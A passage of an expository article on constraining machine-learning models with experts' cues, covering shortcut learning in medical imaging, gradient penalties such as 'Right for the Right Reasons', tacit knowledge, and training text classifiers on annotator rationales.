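# Expert Heuristics as Constraints on What a Machine-Learning Model May Rely On

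## What it means to give a model an expert's cues

A machine-learning model trained on labelled examples will use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not an expert would accept that feature as evidence. For about two decades, researchers have tried to restrict what models rely on by asking experts, such as radiologists or physicists, which features matter and building the answers into training. The approach has several names, including "explanation constraints", "attribution priors" and "learning from rationales". Its supporters hope for models that still work when the hospital, the camera or the patients change. The worry is that a model limited to the features experts use will also miss what those experts overlook.

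A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a convenient first case because radiologists can say fairly clearly what they look for. Air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. According to *Chest X-ray Pneumothorax Segmentation Using EfficientNet-B4 Transfer Learning in a U-Net Architecture* (2025), the air typically appears on a frontal X-ray as a sharp black region along the edge of the lung, with no blood-vessel markings inside it. The black region is a cue, which is a feature of a case that an expert treats as evidence.

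A model may find an easier cue than the expert's. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is visible on the X-ray, so the drain and the diagnosis tend to occur together in hospital archives. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose neural network scored an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found the same pattern, with 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without.

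These gaps are indirect evidence, since a collapse bad enough to need a drain may also be easier to see. They also vary a lot. When Pedersen and colleagues tested MedCLIP, a more recent model trained on both images and medical text, the gap was small (0.840 against 0.812). Still, the model would be most useful for patients who have not yet been diagnosed, and they usually have no drain.

### Ways to use a cue

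Suppose a hospital wants its model to use the black region and ignore the drain. It could ask radiologists to draw masks marking the relevant parts of each image, then train the model with a gradient penalty, which increases the loss whenever small changes outside the marked area alter the model's output.

The model could instead be a concept bottleneck. It would first estimate a few features that radiologists have named, such as "black region along the lung edge" and "vessel markings absent", and then compute the diagnosis from those estimates alone.

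Another option is to train the model to predict the cue as well as the diagnosis, for instance by outlining the pocket of air. The outline is then an auxiliary target. Training on it may push the model towards features that help with both tasks, but the model can still use the drain for the diagnosis.

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, put most methods for learning from human explanations into one probabilistic framework, in which an explanation can serve as a target, an input or a prior on the model's parameters. They use simple regressions to show that the same information can sometimes have the same effect in different roles. In practice, the roles have not worked equally well. In their survey of earlier work on language tasks, they found no case where training a model to produce written explanations as an extra target had improved its performance on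 the task. They call this "surprising and possibly concerning", because a model could evidently learn to write coherent explanations without giving better answers.

The methods also differ in strictness. A hard constraint makes it impossible for the model to rely on the excluded features, for example by erasing the drain from every image or by making the model diagnose only from named concepts. A soft constraint penalizes such reliance, but the model can still use a feature if it reduces error enough. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) uses a soft penalty because expert masks may be imprecise. Drain labels can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five X-rays that an automatic labeller had marked as free of drains, and found a drain in three of them.

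### What experts can tell

Giving a model an expert's cues assumes that the expert can say what they are. Michael Polanyi raised the standard doubt about this in *The Tacit Dimension*, where he starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit knowledge* (2009) notes that learning to read an X-ray was one of his examples.

Polanyi (1962) gives the fuller argument in *Tacit Knowing*. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how she does it. Similarly, medical textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but students must learn to apply the list at the bedside, under a teacher's guidance. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of details. People can attend to a detail itself, or they can rely on it while attending to the whole it belongs to, as everyone does when recognising a face. They usually cannot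 name the details they rely on in this second way.

He cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones.

A tacit heuristic is a rule of thumb that an expert applies but can state only in part. This creates two problems for anyone building a model. The expert's list of cues may be incomplete, in which case a constraint built on it excludes evidence that the expert uses every day. The list may also be wrong, as the reports about the syllables were, since experts' stated rules sometimes differ from the rules their decisions follow. Polanyi allows that careful study can bring some of the hidden details to light, though he adds that such studies are always incomplete.

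### Reliance, shortcuts and blind spots

Reliance is the degree to which changing a feature changes the model's prediction. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use a related measure based on error. They scramble one feature across cases, so that it carries no information about the outcome, and divide the model's error after scrambling by its error before. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means scrambling the feature doubles the model's error.

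Whether it is bad for a model to rely on a feature depends on the feature. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, so it had learned position and ignored shape. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) cites an equally crude medical example, in which the identity of the scanner perfectly predicted the label "hip fracture".

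A blind spot, by contrast, is a real predictive signal that the experts' cues omit or contradict. Geirhos and colleagues touch on this when they remark that in medicine one may want a model to improve on human performance, in which case agreement with the human rule is the wrong goal. In the training data, a blind spot looks just like a shortcut, because both are features that predict the label and that the expert did not mention.

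### A constraint as a prior

Many different models can fit the same training data. In the stars and moons example, a rule based on shape, a rule based on position and a rule that counts white pixels would all have passed the ordinary test. Fisher and colleagues note that this holds for statistical models generally, so two analysts can reach nearly the same accuracy with models that rely on entirely different features.

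D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how arbitrary the outcome can be. They trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting values of the last training stage. All ten did about equally well on the standard test set, so it gave no reason to prefer any one of them. But on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their scores varied more than sampling noise would easily explain.

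A constraint supplies such a reason in advance, and in this sense it is a prior. The connection is exact for a penalty, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) sets out. Training with a penalty means minimising

error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising

exp(−error) × exp(−λ × penalty).

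If the noise in the data is Gaussian, the first factor measures how probable the data are under the model. The second factor, which does not depend on how well the model fits, acts as a prior probability that is higher for models that obey the expert. With a larger λ, stronger evidence is needed to favor a model that disobeys the expert. A hard constraint is the limiting case. It gives every model that uses an excluded feature a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise.

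*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the error of a model that satisfies a constraint. Apart from a small term that shrinks with more data, the bound is the error of the best model in the restricted set plus a term that grows with the size and flexibility of that set. A constraint shrinks the set, which lowers the second term, so the model needs fewer labelled examples. But if the constraint is too strict, the restricted set may contain no good model, in which case more data will not help. Statisticians call this the bias-variance tradeoff.

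D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between constraints that lower a model's accuracy and constraints that don't. Sometimes the candidate models are tied on the training data, and an expert's preference can break the tie without any loss of accuracy on ordinary tests. In other cases the shortcut improves predictions on the training data, so a constraint against using it overrides the data and must lower the model's score there. Their example is the surgical ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs do not show, so the most accurate model for those photographs has to use the ink.

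### A worked example

A small calculation shows what is at stake when the expert overrides the data. Let the outcome be

Y = 2C + U + noise,

where C is the expert's cue and U is a feature that the expert leaves out. C and U are independent of each other and of the noise, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. With plenty of data, a model that may use both features learns to predict 2C + U. A model limited to C learns to predict 2C.

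Excess squared error is the average squared error beyond what the noise makes unavoidable. Suppose first that U is a real signal, so the same equation holds when the model is in use. The full model then has an excess error of 0. The limited model is off by U every time, and the average of U² is 1, so its excess error is 1.

Now suppose U is a shortcut whose sign flips in use, so that Y = 2C − U + noise. The full model still predicts 2C + U, so it misses by 2U and has an excess error of 4. The limited model still misses by U and has an excess error of 1.

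In a milder failure, U stops predicting anything and Y = 2C + noise. A compromise between the two models is a soft constraint, which adds a penalty of λ times the square of the weight on U. Training with this penalty gives U a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which is one half when λ = 1. The excess errors are as follows.

| Model | U is a real signal | U stops predicting | U's sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
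| Full (weight 1 on U) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Soft constraint (weight ½) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Limited to C (weight 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The same exclusion helps in two columns and hurts in one, although the training data are identical in all three. A test set split off from the training data can only reproduce the first column, so the full model will score higher on it even when it is about to fail badly. A drop in ordinary test accuracy alone is therefore poor evidence that a constraint has done harm, and a rise is poor evidence that a model is safe to use elsewhere.

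Measuring reliance does not show whether U is a signal or a shortcut either. If the noise also has variance 1, the full model's squared error on the training distribution is 1, and scrambling U raises it to 3. The ratio of Fisher and colleagues is therefore 3 in both cases, because it describes the model on the data at hand.

A belief about U from some other source would settle the question, and the example shows how strong that belief has to be. Let p be the probability that U's sign will flip, and suppose that otherwise U is a real signal. The full model's expected excess error is 4p and the limited model's is always 1, so exclusion is better once p exceeds one quarter. If U can at worst stop predicting, the threshold rises to one half. An expert therefore needs less certainty to exclude a feature that could become misleading. When the danger is a flip, the best weight on U is 1 − 2p (for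 p up to one half), so a flip probability of one quarter corresponds exactly to the soft constraint in the table. The constraint is then literally a prior, since the strength of the penalty encodes how likely the modeller thinks a flip is.

Real cases are more complicated, partly because features overlap and data are scarce. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a feature can raise a model's error even when that feature adds no information beyond the legitimate ones. In their smallest example, two legitimate features each have a true weight of 2, but the second is zero in the only training case. A model without the extra feature gives the second feature a weight of 0. The extra feature is a mixture of the two legitimate ones, so a model that uses it gives the second feature some weight by accident.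 That weight can be closer to the true value than 0 is, or further away, depending on the mixture, and it is impossible to tell which from the single training case.

Some experiments avoid the uncertainty by planting the shortcut. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), for example, assembled training sets in which 75% of the collapsed-lung cases contained a drain, and reversed the imbalance among the other cases. The experimenters know that the drain is a shortcut because they made it one. This is a fair test of whether a method can remove reliance on a feature, but a much weaker test of the experts, since nobody had to judge whether the feature should be removed. Outside such experiments, somebody has to make that judgment, and the value of an expert's cues to a model depends on whether what they excluded was a shortcut or a signal.

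## Marking features as irrelevant: digits, sugar beet leaves and skin lesions

Experts often find it easier to identify irrelevant features than relevant ones. A dermatologist may struggle to explain why a mole looks suspicious, but she knows that a plaster beside it does not make it harmless. The soft penalty of Ross and colleagues acts on the features that the expert marks as irrelevant, so she does not have to specify the relevant ones.

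### The loss function

The marks form a mask A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if feature j is irrelevant in training example n and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the sum

−Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log pₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here xₙⱼ is the value of feature j, pₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to class k, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the θᵢ are the model's weights.

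The sum starts with cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in classification. It is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. The sum ends with weight decay, which keeps all the weights small and the model smooth. The middle term is new. It adds up the log probabilities of all the classes, takes the input gradient of the total, and squares it wherever the mask is 1, so features with a mask of 0 add nothing to this term.

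A logistic model with two classes shows what this does. Let the model assign probability p to one class and 1 − p to the other, and let feature d have weight w. The gradient of log p with respect to the feature is (1 − p)w, and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −pw. They add up to (1 − 2p)w, so the penalty is

(1 − 2p)² w².

At p = 0.9, the penalty is 2.56 for a weight of 2 and 0.0256 for a weight of 0.2. Dividing the weight by 10 divides the penalty by 100, so the penalty strongly discourages heavy reliance on a feature but barely discourages the small amount that remains.

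The penalty in this formula is also zero at p = 0.5, whatever the weight, so a model can avoid it by predicting 0.5 for everything. Cross-entropy normally prevents this, but not if λ₁ is so large that cross-entropy has little effect on training. Ross and colleagues found that their model then did no better than random guessing.

They also tried penalising the gradient of the probability itself, which worked less well. In the logistic case that gradient is p(1 − p)w, which is close to zero when the model is confident. With a weight of 2 and p = 0.999, its square is about 0.000004, while the penalty based on log probabilities is still nearly 4.

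The loss does nothing to increase reliance on the features the expert approves of. Ross and colleagues considered encouraging such reliance but decided against it. When an image is a clear case, small changes to it should not alter the answer, so even the gradients for relevant features should be small. For other images, nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. The target for irrelevant features is always zero.

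### Planted shortcuts

Their best-known test is Decoy MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a random corner of every image. In the training images, the square's shade depended on the digit (on a scale from 0 to 255, every 3 had a square of shade 180 and every 7 one of shade 80). In the test images, the shade was random. Their network reached 96% test accuracy on the original digits. Adding the squares raised its training accuracy to 99.6% and lowered its test accuracy to 55%. Masking the squares and adding the penalty brought test accuracy back to about 96%.

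A test on tabular data joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that the species always matched the diagnosis. A network trained on this mixture was 92% accurate, but only 81% accurate when the four flower features were removed from the test set. A network trained with a penalty on those features had almost the same accuracy with and without them.

They used a third dataset, of tiny coloured images, to test how many masks an expert would have to draw. A network could classify the images by either of two rules. In one class the four corner pixels all had the same colour, and the three pixels at the top middle all had different colours. In the other class neither was true. Without masks, the network learned the corner rule every time. Masking the corners made it switch to the other rule, but this took about 1,000 masked examples, or 5% of the data. Fifty were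 enough if every training batch included some of them.

Masks also changed how much data the network needed. With everything except the corners masked, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. But masking the corners lowered its accuracy unless the dataset was fairly large, probably because the remaining rule was harder to learn. An expert who rules out an easy shortcut may therefore also have to supply more data.

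Ross and colleagues also describe a procedure for cases where nobody can draw a mask. They train a model, find the features with the largest gradients, mark those as irrelevant, and train another model. Repeating this gives a series of models that rely on different things. On the coloured images, the first model used the corners, the second used the top middle, and the third did no better than chance. On Decoy MNIST, a single repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, though later models sometimes relied on the grey squares again. An expert still has to decide which model to trust, but can do so by comparing a few finished models instead of foreseeing every shortcut.

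### How strong the penalty should be

Modellers usually choose a setting such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best on validation data, which they hold back from training. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut, because a model that uses the grey squares would then score better, and the best λ₁ would appear to be close to zero.

Ross and colleagues suggest increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In their tests, this setting coincided with the highest accuracy on shortcut-free data, and changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference. The rule has no deeper justification, but it doesn't require shortcut-free data.

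Later researchers have often had such data. For example, in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) chose the settings for their decoy digits experiment using validation images whose decoys pointed to the wrong digit. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but a hospital that does not know how its data will change has no such validation set, so it should expect smaller gains than the published ones.

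### Sugar beet leaves

The shortcut in the next case was accidental. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) wanted to detect Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from healthy and infected leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient jelly), and took 2,410 images with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera's red, green and blue.

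Their network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on healthy and on infected leaves) of 99%, which was suspiciously high for a hard task. Heatmaps of the regions that influenced the network showed that it relied on the agar for infected samples, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves did reflect light differently from the agar under healthy ones, but that difference would be useless in a field.

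In explanatory interactive learning, a loop proposed for such cases, the model picks an example and shows its prediction with an explanation, such as a heatmap. The expert corrects the prediction, the explanation or both, and the model trains on the correction. The loop is mainly for cases where the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, since ordinary feedback on labels would not correct these.

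For the sugar beet, the researchers simulated the loop. A plant physiologist judged from the heatmaps that the background was always a wrong reason, so the researchers masked everything except leaf tissue in every image. They then retrained the network with a version of the 2017 penalty that acts on the last convolutional layer, where each feature corresponds to a patch of the image rather than a single pixel. They chose λ₁ by looking at the resulting heatmaps.

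Accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 99% to 95%, as one would expect after removing a feature that still worked there. The researchers had no images from outside the laboratory, so they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with a uniform filler. When the filler was the average color of the background, the original network scored 81% and the corrected one 87%. With the average color of the whole image, they scored 50% and 82%. The correction raised accuracy by 6 points in one case and 32 in the other, so it is hard to predict from these figures how much it would help on a farm.

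The attempt was less successful with ordinary color images. The authors tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but no value made the network ignore the background in every run. They suggest that the hyperspectral network was easier to steer away from the background because the leaf tissue offered a good alternative, mostly at wavelengths that a color photograph does not record.

The hyperspectral result also suggests that experts' cues need not pass on experts' blind spots. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots, yet the corrected network could still classify samples without them. A network limited to the spots could not have done this. The physiologist had ruled out the agar, which she could be confident was irrelevant, so the network could still use signals in the leaf that she could not see.

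### Skin lesions

Many photographs in a public archive of skin lesions show a coloured patch beside the lesion. In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 images from the archive and found patches in about half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. A network trained on these images learned to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion was benign.

The authors located the patches without hand-drawn masks by splitting each image into segments and using a program to pick out those whose color differed clearly from light skin. They then applied their own penalty, CDEP, which works on contributions, whereas the 2017 method works on gradients. CDEP splits the network's output into the patch's contribution and the contribution of everything else, and penalizes the patch's contribution. It also uses less memory, because a gradient penalty requires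 the gradient of a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed for training.

On test images without patches, the ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.87 and the CDEP network 0.89. The 2017 penalty scored 0.75, but the comparison was hardly fair, because the penalty used so much memory that the researchers had to train in small batches and could not search widely for good settings. They also tried dropping every patched image from the training set. This gave 0.88, which is 0.01 below CDEP, and it requires knowing only which images contain a patch.

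Heo and colleagues later reported accuracy on the same task separately for each kind of image, in percent:

| Training method | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Cancerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 |
| Gradient penalty plus altered patches | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

The ordinary network raised a false alarm for 44% of the benign lesions without a patch. The gradient penalty reduced this to 33% but increased the share of cancers missed from 20% to 37%. Some of this may only be a shift in the threshold for calling a lesion cancerous, which a clinic could adjust afterwards. AUROC does not depend on that threshold, and Rieger and colleagues found that CDEP improved it slightly. Still, a network that ignores plasters but misses more cancers is not obviously safer.

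None of these figures covers the most worrying case, a cancer with a patch next to it, because the archive contained no such images.

### Comparing the variants

By 2022 there were enough methods of this kind to classify, and Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) did so in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They divide the interactive loop into four steps: selecting an example, explaining the prediction, obtaining feedback and revising the model. They also compare six methods that differ mainly in how they explain predictions and revise the model.

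Four of the six methods penalise reliance on masked areas but measure it differently. HINT instead rewards the network for attending to the relevant area. The counterexample method adds copies of the training images with the masked area scrambled, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the decoy digits, on pictures of clothes with the same kind of decoy, and on skin lesions without patches.

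| Method | Digits | Clothes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on input gradients (2017) | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Penalty on heatmaps from the last convolutional layer | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Penalty using second derivatives | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| Reward for relevant areas (HINT) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

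The original penalty compares well with its successors. On the clothing images, it fully restored the 89.1% accuracy that the network reached without decoys. HINT brought no improvement there, which supports Ross and colleagues' decision to penalize reliance on irrelevant features, because a network can attend to the garment and the decoy at the same time.

The methods also tolerated careless masks. When the masks covered only half of each decoy, the 2017 penalty improved accuracy on the digits by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for complete masks. It also needed only a few dozen masks. (CDEP gained almost as much from masks in arbitrary places as from correct ones, which makes its results harder to interpret.)

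No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions. Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the patch a heatmap highlights, and the penalty on heatmaps cut this share from 35.2% to 0.9% while accuracy stayed at 88.4%. They take this as a sign that the method works in ways accuracy doesn't capture. It could also mean that training improved the heatmaps but left the network's decisions largely unchanged.

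*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested that possibility. The study pasted pictures of clothes onto photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the garment, or a tint over the whole image. Methods that act on the heatmap increased the share of the heatmap on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on test images with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Using the same masks to create extra training images with the background blanked out raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

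The authors chose λ for each method on those same test images, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the small gains. But their penalty, unlike the 2017 one, depends on the proportion of the gradient that falls outside the garment, not on the gradient's absolute size. Their shortcuts were also less reliable than those in Decoy MNIST, matching the label in 50% to 95% of training images, so the models sometimes relied on them very little in the first place.

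People may judge a model by its explanations, so a method that improves the heatmaps more than the model could lead them to trust the model too much. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 volunteers a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100%. The predictions were the same for everyone, but volunteers who saw explanations that pointed to a wrong rule trusted the classifier less than those who saw correct explanations or none.

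### Flat gradients, single pixels and unknown shortcuts

Part of the problem is that a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. Suppose a network adds 3s² − 2s³ to its score for "benign", where s is 1 if a photograph contains a patch and 0 if it does not. The slope is 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both values. The penalty on the slope is therefore zero on every training image, yet adding a patch raises the score by 1.

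Heo and colleagues prove a similar result for a standard statistical model, the Gaussian process. Setting the gradient to zero at the training points makes the model ignore the feature everywhere only if the model is very smooth. In practice, making it that smooth means using strong weight decay, which also affects legitimate features. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) found that weight decay and two related penalties often suppress causal features along with shortcuts.

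Heo and colleagues propose instead to change the masked pixels during training, searching for the change that most harms the prediction, and to require the right answer anyway. Random changes are not enough when the masked area is large, because independent noise in many pixels averages out and the network can still use the shortcut. Worst-case changes alone also fell short on a hard version of the decoy digits, in which the decoy filled half the image. An ordinary network scored 15.1% there, one trained with the gradient penalty 72.5%, and one trained with worst-case changes 67.6%. Combining the two methods raised the score to 96.9%.

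Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a neighbourhood of each training image, penalising the steepest gradient they can find as the masked pixels vary. They report accuracy on the group of images the model classifies least accurately, such as benign lesions without a patch. Their strictest version, which computes a guaranteed upper limit on the gradient, raised that accuracy from 64.8% under the 2017 penalty to 82.3% on the sugar beet images, and from 63.0% to 71.5% on the skin lesions. The 64.8% figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs. The strictest version relies on a technique that, according to Heo and colleagues, scales poorly to large networks.

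These repairs still need a mask, and some shortcuts aren't confined to a region that a mask could cover. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own color in training and inverted the colors in the test images. An ordinary network and one trained with the 2017 penalty each classified 0.2% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The same pixels carry the color and the shape, so a mask can't hide the color without hiding the shape. CDEP reached 31.0% by penalizing what single pixels contribute on their own, since one pixel has a color but no shape. Rieger and colleagues point out that simply converting the images to grayscale would have solved the problem. Ross and colleagues had already warned that masks are hard to specify when single features, such as pixels, mean nothing to the expert.

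Above all, somebody has to know about the shortcut. The agar was discovered because a score of 99% looked too good and a plant scientist could read the heatmaps. In the skin-lesion archive, people had noticed only the patches. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised their use, the heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which nobody had thought to mark.

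## Training text classifiers on the passages annotators highlight

Someone who labels a film review as favourable has already read the sentence that decided the label, so highlighting it takes little extra effort. Researchers call the highlighted passage a rationale. It marks what the model should use, unlike the masks over agar and plasters, which marked what to ignore.

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko introduced this method in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007), with film reviews from the Internet Movie Database. One of them went through 1,800 reviews with known labels and highlighted the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or to stay away, about 8.6 per review. Annotating film reviews takes no special expertise, but the method is the same for documents that require it.

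### Contrast examples

Their classifier was a linear support vector machine. It gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and calls the review favourable if the total is positive. Write x for the words of a review as a list of numbers, w for the weights, and y for the label (+1 for favourable, −1 for unfavourable). Training looks for the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that satisfy

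y (w · x) ≥ 1

for every training review.

To use the rationales, Zaidan and colleagues copied each review with one highlighted passage deleted. Such a copy, v, is a contrast example. It has lost some of the evidence, so the model should be less sure of the label than it is for the original. This gives a second constraint,

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ,

where μ sets how much the score must fall. Both constraints are soft, each with its own price for violations.

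A review reads, "The acting is superb. I saw it in Boston." Its label is favourable, and the annotator highlights "superb". For simplicity, only "superb" and "Boston" can have weights, s and b, and each word counts as 1 when present. The ordinary constraint is s + b ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy it are s = b = 0.5, so the model weights "Boston" as heavily as "superb".

Deleting "superb" leaves a score of b, so the contrast constraint becomes (s + b) − b ≥ μ, or s ≥ μ. With μ = 0.8, the smallest weights are s = 0.8 and b = 0.2. With μ = 1, "Boston" gets no weight.

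The new constraint sets a minimum for reliance on the highlighted word but doesn't limit reliance on anything else. "Boston" lost weight only because the model now relied mostly on "superb". If many other favourable reviews mentioned Boston, its weight could rise again. The method therefore guards against shortcuts less strongly than the gradient penalty, but it lets the model use signals that the annotator missed.

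With 1,600 training reviews, the rationales raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The test set held only 200 reviews, so the gain amounts to about seven more reviews classified correctly. However, the researchers averaged over nine overlapping training sets and found the difference statistically significant. With rationales for only half of the training reviews, accuracy was 91.7%.

Whether highlighting is a good use of an annotator's time depends on the annotator. The researchers timed four people. Three took 1.6 to 2.4 times as long when they had to highlight passages as well as choose a label, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. The classifier reached 89.3% with 800 highlighted reviews, slightly more than the 88.5% it reached with 1,600 reviews that had only labels. For an annotator who takes twice as long per review, highlighting was therefore a slightly better use of time than labeling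 more reviews, but for the slowest annotator it would have been a poor one.

### Finding the relevant sentence in a trial report

Rationales should matter more in long documents, where most of the text has nothing to do with the label. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, worked with reports of clinical trials. Medical reviewers check these reports for risks of bias, for example whether patients could have known they were getting the placebo, and record sentences that support their judgment. The reports had about 300 sentences each, and reviewers had recorded an average of 0.15 to 0.31 sentences per report, depending on the risk being assessed.

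Their network first learns to classify sentences as supporting a positive judgment, a negative one or neither. It then represents the whole report as a weighted sum of its sentences. Each sentence's weight is the estimated probability that it supports a positive judgment or that it supports a negative one, whichever is higher, so sentences that look irrelevant contribute only a little. A final layer computes the judgment from the weighted sum.

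The table gives accuracy in percent. "Learned weights" refers to a network that learned which sentences matter from the document labels alone. The human figures are rough estimates from reports that two experts assessed, with one expert's assessment arbitrarily treated as correct.

| Task | No rationales | Learned weights | 2007 method | Rationale network | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of patients | 72.6 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 85.0 |
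| Concealment of the assignment | 72.9 | 73.7 | 74.1 | 76.1 | 80.0 |
| Blinding of patients and staff | 74.2 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| Blinding of those measuring outcomes | 63.6 | 63.3 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 83.2 |
| Film reviews | 87.1 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 90.4 | – |

The rationale network gained 2 to 6 points over the same kind of network without rationales. Learned weights gained at most 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the reviewers' marks. The 2007 method also beat a plain support vector machine, by 2.4 points on film reviews and by 0.4 to 2.4 points on the trial reports. The test documents all came from the same collections as the training documents, so these gains are in-distribution.

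### Rationales as something to predict

Later models turn the rationale into an output. One design has two parts, an extractor that selects words from the text and a predictor that sees only the selected words. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained such models by minimising

error on the label + λ × average error on the selection,

where an error on the selection is a disagreement with the human rationale about whether a word belongs to it. The predictor cannot use a word that the extractor has dropped, so each selection acts as a hard constraint.

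They used three collections. MultiRC contains questions about short passages, FEVER contains claims to check against Wikipedia, and E-SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another. Before training any extractor, they tested whether the human rationales were sufficient, meaning that the highlighted words alone lead to the right label. They trained BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, on full texts and then gave it only the human rationales. The table gives accuracy in percent.

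| Collection | BERT, full text | BERT, human rationale only | Extractor trained on rationales | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1 | 73.9 | 67.0 | 71.2 |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.5 |
| E-SNLI | 89.7 | 73.9 | 87.8 | 90.1 |

Showing BERT only the human rationales improved its answers on MultiRC by almost 6 points, so the rationales were useful. Yet the standard extractor did worse than plain BERT on the same dataset. Its selections matched the human ones poorly, and the predictor could not recover the text the extractor had removed.

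In all three collections, the best variant softened the constraint by tagging words as important or unimportant and letting the predictor read both. On MultiRC and E-SNLI, it also treated missing a rationale word as a worse error than including an extra one. This produced a real gain on MultiRC, a smaller one on FEVER, and one on E-SNLI that was not statistically significant. Each result is the best of 36 or 72 variants, which probably inflates the small gains somewhat.

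In a different design, the model writes its rationale in ordinary sentences. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six language models of 140 to 774 million parameters to give a label and then explain it. Because the explanation comes after the label, it serves as an auxiliary target and can influence the label only through what the model learns in training.

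### Effects on shortcuts and on new kinds of text

Ross, Peters and Marasović tested whether writing explanations makes models rely less on giveaway words. Datasets like E-SNLI contain many such words. For instance, "sleeping" tends to appear when paired sentences contradict each other, and "outdoors" when one follows from the other. The researchers picked out 333 test cases in which these clues point to the wrong answer, and added two datasets that others had built to expose shortcuts.

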